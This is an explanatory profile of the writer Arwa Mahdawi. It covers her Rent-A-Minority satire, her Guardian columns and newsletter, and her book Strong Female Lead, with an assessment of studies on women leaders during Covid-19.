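# Arwa Mahdawi: from brand strategist to Guardian columnist

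## Her advertising career and the Rent-A-Minority website

Arwa Mahdawi is a writer and brand strategist who worked in advertising before she became a columnist for the British newspaper the Guardian. *Arwa Mahdawi*, a speaker profile from the RSA, a London learned society, describes her as "London-born, New York-based". *Arwa Mahdawi*, a contributor's note from the American public-radio programme The World, calls her Palestinian/British and lists her subjects as pop culture, marketing, race, technology and women's issues. A brand strategist advises a company on what its brand should stand for, whom it should address and what its advertising should say. In an agency, the strategist decides these things before writers and designers make the campaign.

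Little is documented about how Mahdawi entered advertising. "I started life as a lawyer, and then I moved into advertising," she said in a February 2016 radio interview, excerpted in NPR's *'Rent-A-Minority' Promises A Satirical Solution To Diversity Problems*. Published profiles don't name a university, a law firm or a first agency, or give the date she joined Cummins & Partners, the Australian advertising agency. She was working in its New York office when reporters began to write about her.

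Those reporters, who were drawn to her by her joke website, gave her three different titles within a few weeks. Digiday's *Now there's an 'Uber for minorities'*, an early piece from the marketing trade press, describes her as a partner. In *Uber for diversity*, an article for the Australian trade magazine AdNews, Baker (2016) calls her the agency's chief strategy officer and a colleague, Adam Ferrier, its global chief strategy officer, so her role presumably covered New York. Complex's *We spoke to the mastermind behind viral joke site RentAMinority.com* gives her title as "chief innovation and strategy officer". The titles may all be right, since a partner can also hold an executive post. All three articles present her as senior, but none mentions a client or campaign she worked on.

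### Rent-A-Minority

Mahdawi got the idea for Rent-A-Minority at work, when a man in advertising whom she respected asked whether it was an advantage to be "brown and female" in the business. She asked if he meant positive discrimination, and he said that was more or less it. She told NPR that this bothered her because he was intelligent. If someone like him believed this, the industry's diversity efforts were perhaps making discrimination worse. The barriers remained, while people attributed every success of a minority colleague to affirmative action.

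Alongside the joke, Digiday's reporter cited figures that did not fit well with the man's hunch. The New York City Comptroller's office had found that Black graduates in advertising earned 80 cents for every dollar earned by their white counterparts, and the 3% Conference, which campaigns for women in agencies, said women made up 11 percent of creative directors.

In early February 2016 Mahdawi went to the Stupid Hackathon in New York. A hackathon is an event where people build software quickly. At this one, according to Black Enterprise's *'Rent-A-Minority' Makes You Laugh at America's Diversity Problem*, people from technology and the arts make silly things of no real value. Accounts differ on whether she had the idea for Rent-A-Minority there or just afterwards. The domain name was available, and she built the site in her own time. AdNews presented it as an agency launch, under the line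 "Cummins&Partners do satire", though Baker also called it a passion project unconnected to any of the agency's clients.

Rent-A-Minority pretended to be a start-up that hired out minorities to companies on demand. Its slogan was "Get ethics with our ethnics", and it was aimed at anyone who had just noticed that an awards show, a brochure or a conference panel consisted entirely of white men. Its catalogue of "Featured Minorities", illustrated with stock photographs, included a Smiling Muslim Woman, who came with a money-back guarantee that she did not support ISIS, and an Intellectual Black Guy, who would stand next to customers while they made racist remarks at parties. According to Gale in *Rent-A-Minority Website Cracks Wise, but Educates*, the site claimed to have vetted everyone to make sure that nobody was "too black", "too Muslim" or "too much of a feminist". Its supposed satisfied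 customers included a "Rudy Kipling", whose burden the service had relieved, and a "Marc Angryseen", a play on the name of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

Rent-A-Minority satirized tokenism, the practice of including a few people from minorities for appearance while leaving the institution unchanged. Mahdawi explained this in the site's FAQ, which The Mary Sue's *Satirical Rent-a-Minority Site Mocks Fake Diversity* reprinted at length. She wrote that companies make sure enough women and people of colour appear on their websites but do not take the same care over who sits on their boards.

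The site's point is sharper in its conditions for signing up as a minority than in its catalogue. The first condition was "Your minority-ness must be evident in photographs," so the company had no interest in people from poor backgrounds, because poverty doesn't show in a photograph. It wanted some disabled people, but mainly good-looking ones in wheelchairs. Mahdawi told Black Enterprise that the biggest issue was income inequality, which hits women and non-white people hardest, and that large firms ran diversity schemes while paying their minority cleaners less than the minimum wage.

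The phrase "Uber for diversity" refers to the ride-hailing company, which was then the usual comparison for any business that delivered something at the press of a button. Mahdawi told Baker that her site stood where two trends met, "the lets-talk-about-diversity economy; and the on-demand economy". If technology could bring anything to the door in minutes, she said, "why not a minority?" The format also fits the behaviour she was mocking, which she described as a cycle. Organisers announce their speakers, people on Twitter point out that all of them are white men, the organisers scramble to find a woman or a non-white person, and then they congratulate themselves. The scrambling organisers need one person, quickly, for one afternoon. An on-demand service would meet that need, so Mahdawi hardly had to exaggerate the existing practice.

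### How it spread

According to Mic's *Rent-A-Minority Is Here to Solve All Your #OfficeSoWhite Dilemmas*, Digiday noticed the site first. Mahdawi then asked Anil Dash, a technology entrepreneur and blogger with more than half a million followers, to tweet about it, which he did. The week after, she wrote in the Guardian about where the idea had come from and mentioned that some people were taking it seriously. Mic's account omits some of the early coverage. Baker's article appeared on 12 February, and the Boston news site BostInno had the story by the same day. NPR broadcast its interview with her nationally on *All Things Considered* on 18 February. The BBC had also spoken to her by 21 February, according to ATTN:'s *Rent-A-Minority Website Is Perfectly Racist* (2016).

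The traffic figures rise in step with this:

| Reported by | Visits or views | People signing up |
|---|---|---|
| Mail & Guardian, for the first week | 91,000 clicks | not given |
| Complex | nearly 100,000 visits | more than 500 |
| Black Enterprise, for under two weeks | close to 400,000 page views, 190,000 unique visitors | not given |
| ABC13, later | almost half a million page views | more than 1,000 |

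The first row comes from *Satirical website brings all the bigots to the yard*, which the Mail & Guardian published in South Africa on 19 February 2016, and the last comes from ABC13, a Houston television station. The counts mix clicks, visits and page views, so they show little more than a steep rise in traffic.

Mahdawi denied having planned any of it. She told Complex that she would love to be able to engineer something viral, since that would be very useful in her job, but that if she had expected the attention she would never have had the application form go to her own email. She probably didn't foresee the scale of the response. Still, once the site had started to spread, she asked Dash for a tweet and followed it with a newspaper article, as a person in advertising would know to do.

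The "Intellectual Black Guy" on the home page came from a stock photograph, and Mahdawi looked for the man on Twitter. He was Silas Lekgoathi, a photographer and stock model in South Africa. He liked the site and told her it let people point at the subject and say how true and funny it was. The Mail & Guardian asked Haley McEwen, of the Wits Centre for Diversity Studies in Johannesburg, about the practice the site mocked. McEwen thought managers do not see themselves as part of the change they are supposed to bring about, and act mainly to avoid a fine.

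### The enquiries from businesses

The best-known part of the story is that real companies tried to use the service, though Mahdawi sounded less certain of this at first. She told Refinery29 in 2016 that she had received "a couple of emails from organizations", one with a big bank's name on it, and said, "I actually kind of think that they were serious." She told NPR about a few emails from people at places "like, big banks", asking whether the service had reached Singapore yet, and said she liked to give people the benefit of the doubt. Later in 2016, at TEDxHamburg, she described genuine enquiries from big companies, which she would not name. Years afterwards, in a column for advertisers, she again called the enquiries genuine and joked that she could have made tons of money.

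The doubt about whether the enquiries were serious faded as the story was retold. Every version comes from Mahdawi, none includes a company's name, and someone who wrote to ask about Singapore may have been playing along. Still, the enquiries are plausible. Readers told her about serious services like hers, including one in Sweden that finds diverse speakers for panels, and a hurried events manager could well have mistaken her site for another of these. A handful of people probably did think it was a real business, but that is too few to make a market.

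The thousand sign-ups are weaker evidence of confusion, though Mahdawi cited them as such in Hamburg. Her account to Complex suggests that many applicants understood the joke and used the form to say so: "I get it. I am the ethnically ambiguous person." She later put some of these messages on the site under the heading "Stories". In one, an Asian-American woman described a diversity training session where the facilitator called the only other Asian woman in the room by the writer's name. An amputee wrote about inspiring people just by being places, without knowing what those people were inspired to do.

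### The case for joking

In every interview, Mahdawi has given much the same reason for using humour. She says people avoid the subject of diversity because they find it depressing or stressful and worry about saying the wrong thing. She told Gale, who was writing for the events-industry magazine *Convene*, that a joke reaches "people whose ears might otherwise be closed". She told Complex that she did not know exactly why humour worked, but suggested that people who laugh may feel that they have got the point themselves and that nobody is pointing a finger at them.

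Mahdawi's evidence of the site's effect is the mail she received. She estimated that about 90 percent of the early responses were positive, and several people told her that the site had helped them raise the issue with a manager without putting the manager on the defensive. These accounts come from people who liked the site enough to write to her. Nobody seems to have asked whether any company changed how it hired or promoted people as a result.

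Mahdawi explained the thinking behind the joke most fully in her TEDx talk, whose transcript is on the subtitling platform Amara. She introduces herself as "three minorities for the price of one", because she is brown, gay and female and lets an employer tick three boxes, and then plays a founder presenting a revolutionary service. After dropping the act, she argues that tokenism does too little good and also causes harm. It breeds resentment in white men, who come to think that women like her are on an escalator to the top. It also hurts the person who gets the job. One woman had written to her about replacing a "smiley Asian woman" at a consulting firm and finding that she was the only person of colour there and had filled the one slot for someone ethnically ambiguous.

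Her remedies were mostly practical. She told the audience that orchestras began auditioning musicians behind a screen in the 1970s, and that the share of women they accepted rose. GapJumpers had applied the idea to office jobs by giving candidates anonymous tasks in place of a CV. It reported that 60 percent more minority applicants reached the interview, though the figure needs some caution because the company sells the method. The site's own advice was to pay interns, so that people without rich parents can afford to take the post, and to learn how to search for speakers. She also told Gale that technology companies had spent millions on recruiting people and then lost them because the companies' culture had not changed.

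She also told the Hamburg audience that diversity was "the profitable thing to do", and quoted figures for how much better mixed teams perform. Such comparisons cannot easily separate cause from effect, since successful companies may find it easier to hire widely. Her argument is also a little at odds with the website, where the fictional founder uses profit as an excuse, complaining that tackling inequality distracts businesses from maximising it. A strategist might see no conflict, since the talk and the website had different audiences.

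Mahdawi would have liked to drop the word "diversity". She said it assumes a "nucleus of normal" with everyone else arranged around it, and she preferred to talk about equality.

### Writing for advertisers

Mahdawi left the agency soon afterwards, and a 2016 podcast introduced her as a freelance journalist and strategist. When Gale interviewed her a few years after the site's launch, she was a Guardian columnist and freelance brand strategist. The joke site had become one of her professional credentials, and PCMA's *Arwa Mahdawi*, a profile from the association of event organisers that publishes *Convene*, recommended her as a speaker on race, inclusion, pop culture and technology.

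Mahdawi stayed connected to advertising by writing columns for the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), the international body for companies that buy advertising. The columns on her WFA author page, *Arwa Mahdawi*, are undated, but one looks back on the best work of 2022. Their subjects include Pride month, ageing, the metaverse, AI and the European Union's plans for environmental claims.

The WFA's members are the clients of advertising agencies, and Mahdawi makes a business case to them in her columns, as she did in Hamburg. In *Want to produce great work? Stop treating your advertising agencies like dirt*, she tells clients that the relationship is "in dire need of a reset" and that they will get better work if they treat agencies better. *Trust me when I tell you this about the state of creativity* turns to the agencies' role, arguing that campaigns improve only once agencies can persuade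 clients to trust them. In a third column, on the decline in creative effectiveness (roughly, the commercial return on inventive advertising), she asks why everyone calls creativity a superpower but is afraid to use it.

Mahdawi returned to the subject of her website in a later column, *Scared to speak up about DEI or sustainability in the current environment?* DEI, by then the standard abbreviation for diversity, equity and inclusion, covers company programmes meant to widen the range of people whom a firm hires, hears and promotes. The column opens with the story of Rent-A-Minority. In 2016 she had complained that companies talked endlessly about diversity and did nothing, but in this column she addresses readers who have become afraid to talk about it at all, and urges them to be bold.

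## Her Guardian columns and newsletter

In the same WFA column, Mahdawi admits to missing out on another fortune. Before the website existed, she wrote a Guardian feature about Bitcoin when one coin cost $32, but she didn't buy any. The feature is very probably the explainer that The Billfold, a personal-finance blog, recommended that March in *Bitcoins and Gold Coins* (2013). The price fits, since Bitcoin rose past $32 at the end of February 2013.

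Mahdawi's piece was the first about Bitcoin that The Billfold's blogger had understood, and the blogger picked out a passage about crime. In it, Mahdawi acknowledged that people often used Bitcoin for dubious ends, then compared it with cash. The US Treasury had printed three billion $100 bills in the 2012 fiscal year, and 80 percent of them went overseas, where, according to a market strategist she quoted, many were used to pay for drugs, arms and human trafficking. The comparison gives newcomers a familiar way to think about Bitcoin, though it doesn't show that criminals used the two currencies to the same degree.

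The Guardian does not seem to have announced when Mahdawi became a columnist, so the date must be inferred from bylines and biographical notes. She was still at the agency in February 2016, when she wrote for the paper about Rent-A-Minority. A note in The World, published after the site's launch with an article that looks ahead to the 2020 census, describes her as a writer and brand strategist and doesn't mention the Guardian. This is weak evidence, because such notes are short and editors seldom update them. The first firm date is 15 December 2018, when the scholar Kristen Ghodsee (2018), in *Arwa Mahdawi's This Week in Patriarchy*, thanked "The Guardian's Arwa Mahdawi" for recommending an interview with Ghodsee to readers of the paper's newsletter. Mahdawi therefore went from occasional to regular contributor sometime between February 2016 and December 2018.

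### The Week in Patriarchy

The Guardian launched The Week in Patriarchy, its email newsletter on gender and politics, on 20 January 2017, the day of Donald Trump's first inauguration and the eve of the Women's March on Washington. Its first writer was Jessica Valenti, an American feminist author who already had a column in the paper. According to MediaPost, a media trade publication, she called Trump's win a "political and cultural loss for women" and offered to help readers cope with the next four years. Her first edition included information about the march, recommended reading and a video of a baby turtle trying to eat a large strawberry.

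Mahdawi had taken over the newsletter by the time of Ghodsee's post, less than two years later. She had kept its recommended reading, where Ghodsee's interview appeared.

The editions of summer 2026 open with an essay. In June Mahdawi led with "DC's renovated pool reflects the Trump administration's dangerous hubris". Trump had ordered an expensive renovation of the Lincoln Memorial's reflecting pool, and his side had declared it a success, but the algae soon came back. Using the same method as in her Bitcoin feature, Mahdawi treats the pool as a symbol of an administration that declares victory too early, and her larger example is the conflict with Iran.

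The essay, about algae in a pond, has little obvious connection to patriarchy, and much of the gender news in this edition comes in the short items that follow. These include a debate over maternity leave in Japan, the return of medication abortion in Missouri and an argument about the label "feminist". Others concern a diplomatic quarrel involving Italy's prime minister, health worries at a military base, and a court ruling that widened the definition of terrorism to include some civil disobedience. This arrangement is useful because few readers would open an email about Japanese maternity leave, but they may well read three lines about it after the essay.

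Other editions lead with subjects closer to the newsletter's name. "Tom Kean got months of paid sick leave – after voting against it for others", from July 2026, is about a Republican congressman who was absent for four months while being treated for depression. Mahdawi faults him for keeping quiet about the absence and contrasts it with his record of opposing paid leave for other people. The edition goes on to cover other subjects, including violence against women in the US Army, and has some light animal stories, as there was a turtle at the start.

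Mahdawi criticises Democrats as well as Republicans. In "Jill Biden's book is the last thing we need right now" (June 2026), she criticises the former first lady's memoir for playing down concerns about Joe Biden's mental sharpness and for avoiding Gaza. She then discusses the Democratic Party's review of its 2024 defeat, which also had gaps.

### What she writes about

Mahdawi now writes much more than the weekly column on "everything from politics to pop culture" that her publisher, Hachette, credits her with. In June 2026 she published at least sixteen pieces in the Guardian, about four of them in the newsletter's format. Some of that summer's columns are slight. She wrote about adding creatine, a muscle-building supplement, to her breakfast, and reported a modest improvement in her mood and workouts. She also wished that the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen had not revived his character Ali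 G, whose cannabis jokes she found stale.

The political columns often start from a number or a document. "Staff turnover is rampant under Trump 2.0 – with insidious results" (July 2026) discusses a report by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the federal government. The report counted 27 Senate-confirmed officials who had left cabinet departments in Trump's second term, nearly 150 percent more than at the same stage of his first. Mahdawi thinks the departures, which could easily be read as a sign of incompetence, are useful to the president because he can fill the posts with acting officials whom the Senate has not confirmed. The figures show how many people left, but not whether anybody wanted the vacancies for that purpose. To support that part of her case, she cites Project 2025, the conservative plan for a stronger executive, and recent Supreme Court decisions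 that enlarged presidential power.

Mahdawi wrote two columns about wealth in June 2026. "Think Musk the billionaire was bad? Brace yourself for Musk the trillionaire", written before Elon Musk became the first trillionaire, describes how a fortune of that size turns into power. Her examples are his money for Trump's campaign, his part in government decisions and the dismantling of USAID, the American foreign-aid agency. After he briefly passed the mark, conservative commentators said that he had earned it and that his critics were envious. Mahdawi replied in "Doubt that Elon Musk 'earned' his trillion?" that the fortune also owed a great deal to early privilege, favourable regulation and election spending.

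Mahdawi is sometimes more sceptical about gender than the newsletter's title might suggest. "Is heterosexuality hopeless?" (June 2026) deals with heteropessimism, the habit of publicly despairing of relationships between men and women. Mahdawi thinks a small group of very online writers has exaggerated it. She thinks misogyny and capitalism explain more about how men and women get on than any general despair does, and that heterosexuality is in no danger.

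Her years in advertising show in what she notices about politicians. Writing in July 2026 about defence secretary Pete Hegseth's campaign against beards in the military, she treats the grooming rules as image control in a movement that values branding and loyalty above competence. In June she criticised vice-president JD Vance for promoting a memoir during negotiations with Iran, which she saw as using public office for a personal brand. She has also written for both advertisers and Guardian readers about Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur who spends millions trying to reverse his biological age. She opened a column on ageing for the WFA with a joke about him: "He's 45 and looks…42." In August 2026 she wrote in the Guardian that Johnson and his girlfriend were collecting and analysing menstrual blood in the name of women's health. Mahdawi accepted that medical research has neglected the subject,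 but pointed out that neither of them was a highly credentialed researcher and that their company sells supplements and was preparing products for women.

That column does not fit well with the main complaint against her. In Splice Today's *The Guardian's War on Uncomfortable Truths* (2026), a writer describes her columns as a routine in which she picks a target, assigns motives, skips the argument and delivers a moral verdict. He has a personal grievance against her. In 2024 he argued that the singer Taylor Swift might be a poor role model, and he says Mahdawi painted him as a "cartoon misogynist" without answering any of his points.

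He wrote about Mahdawi again in response to her column on Jesse Watters, a television host who had said that many Americans were not eager for a female president. The writer calls Watters a Trump lackey and declines to defend him, but he thinks it is worth discussing whether high office rewards traits that are on average more common in men, such as a taste for risk and emotional detachment in a crisis. He cites Margaret Thatcher as proof that a woman can have these traits. He says Hillary Clinton and Kamala Harris lost because voters did not trust them, whereas Mahdawi attributes such failures to prejudice.

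He has a point about motives. In the column on beards, for instance, Mahdawi traces Hegseth's interest in grooming partly to an old personal embarrassment, which doesn't show whether the rule is a good one. But "skips the argument" is too sweeping. She gave reasons for doubting Johnson that would hold whatever his motives were, and her column on staff turnover relies on a published count. In August 2026, in "Sure, 'Woke 1' had its issues", she also conceded that progressives went too far in places between about 2018 and 2021, and asked them to learn from it while attending to immigration detention, abortion bans and Gaza. The Splice Today essay does not quote a sentence from either of the columns it attacks.

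### Palestinians and Gaza

Mahdawi wrote about Palestinians well before the war in Gaza. On 30 August 2022 the Guardian ran her piece "For anyone with Palestinian roots like me, Netflix's sitcom Mo is groundbreaking TV", about a series by the Palestinian-American comedian Mo Amer. She praised the show and complained that popular culture and the media rarely portray Palestinians well. Being Palestinian, she wrote, means "constantly being told you don't exist", or hearing from certain pro-Israel voices that it is antisemitic to say you exist.

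Adam Levick called this last remark a smear. He monitors the British media for CAMERA, an American group that campaigns against what it regards as anti-Israel coverage. He wrote that she had given no example of anyone making that accusation, that Netflix had announced a collection of 32 Palestinian films the year before, and that a Guardian columnist was hardly being silenced. His first objection is fair, since she accused real people without naming any of them. The film collection also weakens her claim slightly, but her job doesn't, because she was writing about what audiences get to see of Palestinians.

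In November 2023, five weeks into the Israel-Hamas war, she published "Is it too much to ask people to view Palestinians as humans? Apparently so". In its first sentence she says she never again wants to hear Western democracies lecture the world on human rights. Scott Detrow of NPR interviewed her about the column on 12 November, and WAMC's *Writer says Palestinian lives are undervalued* (2023) gives the full transcript. Hamas had killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October. Health officials in Gaza put the Palestinian dead at more than 11,000, and Mahdawi said over 5,000 of them were children.

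Much of the interview was about whose deaths people believe in. President Biden had said in late October that he had "no confidence in the number that the Palestinians are using". Mahdawi told Detrow that Biden was saying Palestinians were not "worthy of being believed". Detrow mentioned that the White House had since accepted that thousands had died. Mahdawi's reading goes beyond Biden's words, which could express mistrust of a health ministry under Hamas, though he said "the Palestinians" and did not distinguish them from the ministry.

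In the column, she had condemned Hamas and asked that "the absolute condemnation goes both ways". She also told Detrow that interviewers always press Palestinians to condemn violence, but that she never hears them ask Israeli commentators to condemn the occupation or the killing of Palestinians. She gave no figures to support this impression.

Detrow also played a clip of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, saying that the United States did not want to see firefights in hospitals. Mahdawi replied that this was not enough from a government whose taxpayers were paying for the war, and that Washington could "pick up the phone" and stop it at any moment. She didn't explain why Israel would obey. American money does give Washington leverage, though, and she thought it also made her and other taxpayers complicit. She said that people who call the conflict complex forget that human rights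 and human dignity are not complex.

Outside the Guardian, Mahdawi has written satire about the same war. *Atrocity in security / Blasphemy on Easter*, an issue of the online publication Flaming Hydra that she shares with Kelly, includes her essay "How To Be Productive During A Genocide". The essay uses the same satirical approach as her earlier Rent-A-Minority. She adopts the cheerful tone of a self-improvement column and finds that the destruction of Gaza has "silver linings", one of which is that she drinks less.

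Mahdawi complained about unequal standards again in June 2026, after the British government barred the American commentators Hasan Piker and Cenk Uygur from the UK. She argued that governments were punishing people who draw attention to what Israel does in Gaza, while pro-Israel figures who had used harsher language faced no such consequences.

Another column that month drew the harshest criticism. In "From Goop to 'Gwynocide'", published on 12 June, she attacked the actress Gwyneth Paltrow for advertising luxury apartments in Israel while Palestinians were losing their homes, and compared the situation to *The Zone of Interest*, a 2023 film about the family of Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz. Levick replied in *Antisemitism at London-based 'Guardian' is worse than you think* that the building is in Herzliya, some 50 miles from Gaza, and that she had portrayed Israeli civilians as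 accessories to "Nazi-like evil". He considers any comparison of Israeli policy to Nazi policy antisemitic, and says the most widely accepted definition of antisemitism supports him. The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, published a second article by him on the column, headlined "The Guardian's 'Nazification' of Jews".

The film shows a family living comfortably beside an atrocity, which is presumably the similarity Mahdawi meant. Levick would not accept that as a defence, since the comparison still likens Israelis to the Höss family. Mahdawi does not appear to have answered him in print.

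## Strong Female Lead, her 2021 book on leadership

Mahdawi's first book has a forerunner in *The secret weapon in the fight against coronavirus*, a column the Guardian published on 11 April 2020, a few weeks into the first lockdowns. In it, she pointed out that Germany, Taiwan and New Zealand all had women leaders and were all handling the virus exceptionally well. According to the subheading, being a woman didn't make anyone better at managing a pandemic, but women "generally have to be better in order to become leaders".

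Hodder Studio, an imprint of the British publisher Hodder & Stoughton, bought the world rights to *Strong Female Lead* directly from Mahdawi, presumably in the autumn of 2020, since she told the trade magazine The Bookseller that people had been saying "now more than ever" for six months. The imprint planned to publish in June 2021, but the book came out on 25 November, according to Hachette UK's page for it. The retailer Book Curl dates the same hardback 1/25/2021, probably 11/25/2021 with a digit missing. The hardback is subtitled "Lessons from Women in Power", and the May 2022 paperback is subtitled "Rethinking Leadership in a World Gone Wrong". Hachette New Zealand lists the book under Sceptre and the charity Books2Africa lists it under Coronet, both of which are also Hodder & Stoughton imprints.

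### The argument

In her 2013 book *Lean In*, Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior executive at Facebook, advised women to be more assertive at work. Mahdawi thinks this advice asks women to meet a bad standard. According to the announcement of her launch-day talk at the How To Academy in London, the current model of leadership "elevates 'masculine' traits, and pathologises 'feminine' ones". In this view, people mistake confidence for competence, so charlatans reach the top, and women who hope to join them learn to behave the same way. The results are said to include financial collapse, a mishandled pandemic, environmental damage and weakened democracies. Some women in power have done well by building trust, collaborating and acting decisively, and Mahdawi wants everyone, including men, to learn from them.

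The link between these failures and a masculine style of leadership is the hardest part of the argument to prove, because men have held most of the top posts and so were in charge during the successes too. The claim about confidence is easier to defend, because it describes how people choose leaders and would hold even if no woman had ever governed well.

Mahdawi interviewed several of the women to find out what they do differently. She spoke to Madeleine Albright, the first woman to serve as US secretary of state; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister; Amina Mohammed, the deputy secretary-general of the United Nations; the British Labour MP Nadia Whittome; and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. Interviews like these are better evidence of how a leader thinks she makes decisions than of whether her habits explain her results.

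### Self-doubt as an example

Mahdawi also discusses impostor syndrome in the book. People with impostor syndrome feel that they have succeeded by luck and will soon be found out. She begins with the New York governor Andrew Cuomo, who she says has none of it, and then turns to women who have admitted to it. ThePrint, an Indian news site, ran the discussion as an extract under the headline *What made Jacinda Ardern, Michelle Obama, Sanna Marin successful?*

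Her main example is Ardern, then prime minister of New Zealand. In December 2020 Ardern told John Kirwan, a former rugby international who campaigns on mental health, that when she doubts herself she asks why. She may need to prepare more or think harder about a decision, so the doubt serves as a check on her work.

Robinson told Mahdawi that self-doubt had been a "complete asset" in her career. When women leaders meet, she said, they tend to discuss what they did badly and what they learned from it, and she doesn't hear men having those conversations. But she was also confident. She spent a year at Harvard Law School, in the class of 1968, while young Americans were protesting against the Vietnam War and joining civil-rights programmes. She went home with what her future husband called her "Harvard Humility", stood for the Irish Senate the following year and won a seat at twenty-five. Mahdawi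 concludes that leaders need enough confidence to avoid paralysis, but not so much that it intoxicates them.

She supports this with research but handles it unevenly. People often say that men apply for a job when they meet 60 percent of the requirements and women only when they meet all of them. Mahdawi rightly warns that the figure doesn't come from a study, but two sentences later she draws a lesson from "that study". She also cites an analysis of thousands of 360-degree reviews, in which colleagues at every level rate a manager. Women scored higher than men on seventeen of nineteen leadership skills but rated themselves lower until about the age of forty. The researchers suggested that lower confidence might have made the younger women more open to feedback and so better leaders. The ratings would also fit the simpler explanation that the women were good at their jobs and underrated themselves.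 Her third source, a 2019 study of learning in general from the University of California, Berkeley, found that people become most curious when they discover that they were wrong about something.

Successful people are also a poor sample for judging the effects of self-doubt. Ardern and Robinson became leaders despite any self-doubt they had, and interviews with leaders leave out the women whom it stopped.

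Mahdawi contrasts Ardern with Boris Johnson, whom she presents as driven by ego. In December 2020 he promised Britain five days of relaxed Covid rules over Christmas, said it would be "inhuman" to cancel, and cancelled three days later. She attributes the muddle to his wish to be liked, which colleagues had often remarked on. But a politician desperate to be liked doesn't sound free of self-doubt, so Johnson is an awkward opposite to Ardern.

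### Whether the traits belong to women

In the extract, Mahdawi says that girls hear from an early age that they shouldn't be too loud or too clever, and that they come to believe it. Ghodsee's one-sentence notice in *2023 Reading Challenge* similarly defines feminine characteristics as "those characteristics that girls are socialized into cultivating more than boys". Both accounts weaken an obvious objection to the book, that it treats empathy, humility and collaboration as natural to women. If upbringing produces these traits, men can acquire them too, and Mahdawi's advice to men makes sense.

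This reply is uncomfortable because Mahdawi calls the conditioning "insidious" but recommends the self-doubt it produces. She would presumably say that some women have made good use of something that harmed them, which is roughly what Ardern describes.

In a Goodreads review of *Strong Female Lead*, a reader called Monika puts the objection differently. She thinks Mahdawi should have said which qualities make a good leader before discussing gender. This is logically fair, but Mahdawi also wants to explain why people undervalue these qualities, and her explanation is that they associate them with women. According to another reader, she opens the book by observing that men seldom take women leaders as role models, and she couldn't address that habit without mentioning gender.

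The April 2020 column suggests that women must be better than men to become leaders, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation about upbringing. If so, the women in office will be unusually able whatever their style. Men would gain little from imitating them, and the remedy would be to judge male candidates as strictly as female ones. Mahdawi comes close to this in the extract, when she says we should encourage more men to be competent rather than confident.

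### Women leaders and Covid-19

Many of the book's examples come from the pandemic, and well before it came out, researchers had started to check whether such examples were typical. *Leading the Fight Against the Pandemic* (Garikipati and Kambhampati, 2021) and *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* found fewer deaths in countries with women leaders. But *Gender in the time of COVID-19* (Windsor, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2020), *Women Leaders and Pandemic Performance* (Piscopo, 2020) and *Pandemic Performance* (Aldrich and Lotito, 2020) found no statistically significant difference.

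| Study | Sample | Result for countries with women leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Garikipati and Kambhampati | 194 countries, 20 with women leaders, to 19 May 2020 | about 1,900 fewer deaths than in similar countries with male leaders |
| *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* | 99 countries | 38% fewer deaths, 25.4% fewer cases |
| Windsor and colleagues | 175 countries, 16 with women leaders, up to 120 days into each outbreak | no significant difference in deaths per head |
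| Piscopo | 38 countries, mostly rich, 7 with women leaders, to 1 June 2020 | 15.9 deaths per 100,000 people against 16.5, not significant |
| Aldrich and Lotito | worldwide policy records to 19 June 2020 | no significant difference in the timing of stay-at-home orders, school closures or information campaigns |

Garikipati and Kambhampati paired each country led by a woman with the male-led country most like it in income, population, density and share of people over 65, then compared total deaths. The gap remained when they also matched countries on health spending or gender equality, so it doesn't simply reflect more equal countries electing more women. But using total deaths rather than deaths per head gives a few large outbreaks a great deal of weight. When they left out the United States, the estimated gap fell from about 1,940 deaths to 1,350. It was still significant, though it's hard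 to see why they describe such changes as strengthening the result.

They also found that women leaders locked down sooner, after about 24 fewer deaths than male leaders. Aldrich and Lotito counted days from the first recorded case and found almost no difference, with averages of 22.6 days for women and 23.6 for men. Both results can be right, because a country whose outbreak grows slowly will have fewer deaths on any given day. In that case, the lower death count at lockdown is weak evidence of how decisive the leader was. Women leaders also closed schools four days later on average, although the difference could be due to chance.

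Nearly all of Windsor and colleagues' estimates pointed towards fewer deaths under women, but none was significant. These null results also need some care, because an analysis with sixteen women leaders, and complete data for only twelve of their countries, could easily miss a moderate effect. Windsor and colleagues suspect that the popular belief came from selective reporting. Vietnam, with a male leader, 97 million people and a land border with China, had recorded fewer than 40 deaths and got little attention. Belgium had a woman prime minister and a high death count, partly because Belgium counted suspected cases in nursing homes.

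Piscopo attributes the pattern to a third factor. Women in 2020 mostly governed wealthy democracies with honest administrations and citizens who trusted them, and such countries should cope well with an epidemic whoever is in charge. Among eleven of these high-capacity countries, the six led by women averaged 18.6 deaths per 100,000 and the five led by men averaged 27.9, a difference that is not statistically significant in so small a group. Her explanation is plausible, but eleven countries are too few to establish it.

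A modest early advantage is possible, but the studies don't establish its cause, and they cover only the early part of the pandemic. Mahdawi cites none of them in the extract, where she relies on individual leaders, and readers' accounts suggest that she does the same elsewhere in the book. According to a Goodreads reviewer called Alastair, one of her strongest cases is K. K. Shailaja, the health minister of the Indian state of Kerala, who dealt with the deadly Nipah virus and then with Covid-19. Shailaja worked closely with local communities, didn't talk down to them and avoided the language of war, while the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was holding packed rallies. She is a good example of the style Mahdawi admires, but Piscopo's point also applies at the state level, because Kerala had a strong public health system long before Shailaja ran it. A writer could also use Mahdawi's method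 to reach the opposite conclusion by choosing Vietnam and Belgium.

Garikipati and Kambhampati, like Mahdawi, reject the advice to lean in, but their claim is narrower than hers. They think that different situations call for different kinds of leader, so a country needs a variety of them. They also raise the possibility that differences in empathy between men and women have neurobiological causes that upbringing can't explain. Anyone citing their result in support of the book would need to leave that possibility out, because it brings back the idea of natural female traits.

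Piscopo also warns that voters already tend to punish women more harshly than men for governing through a crisis, and that making women leaders icons of the pandemic could increase the disappointment if things got worse.

### Reception

Hodder promoted the book with praise from writers and broadcasters. Scarlett Curtis said she was giving a copy to each of her brothers, and Musa Okwonga called it "bold, rigorous and lyrical". Sirin Kale, a Guardian journalist who chaired the paper's launch event, also endorsed it. Hachette UK quotes only one line from the press, from the magazine *Woman's Own*, which calls the book timely. Full press reviews are hard to find, so most of the independent criticism comes from readers.

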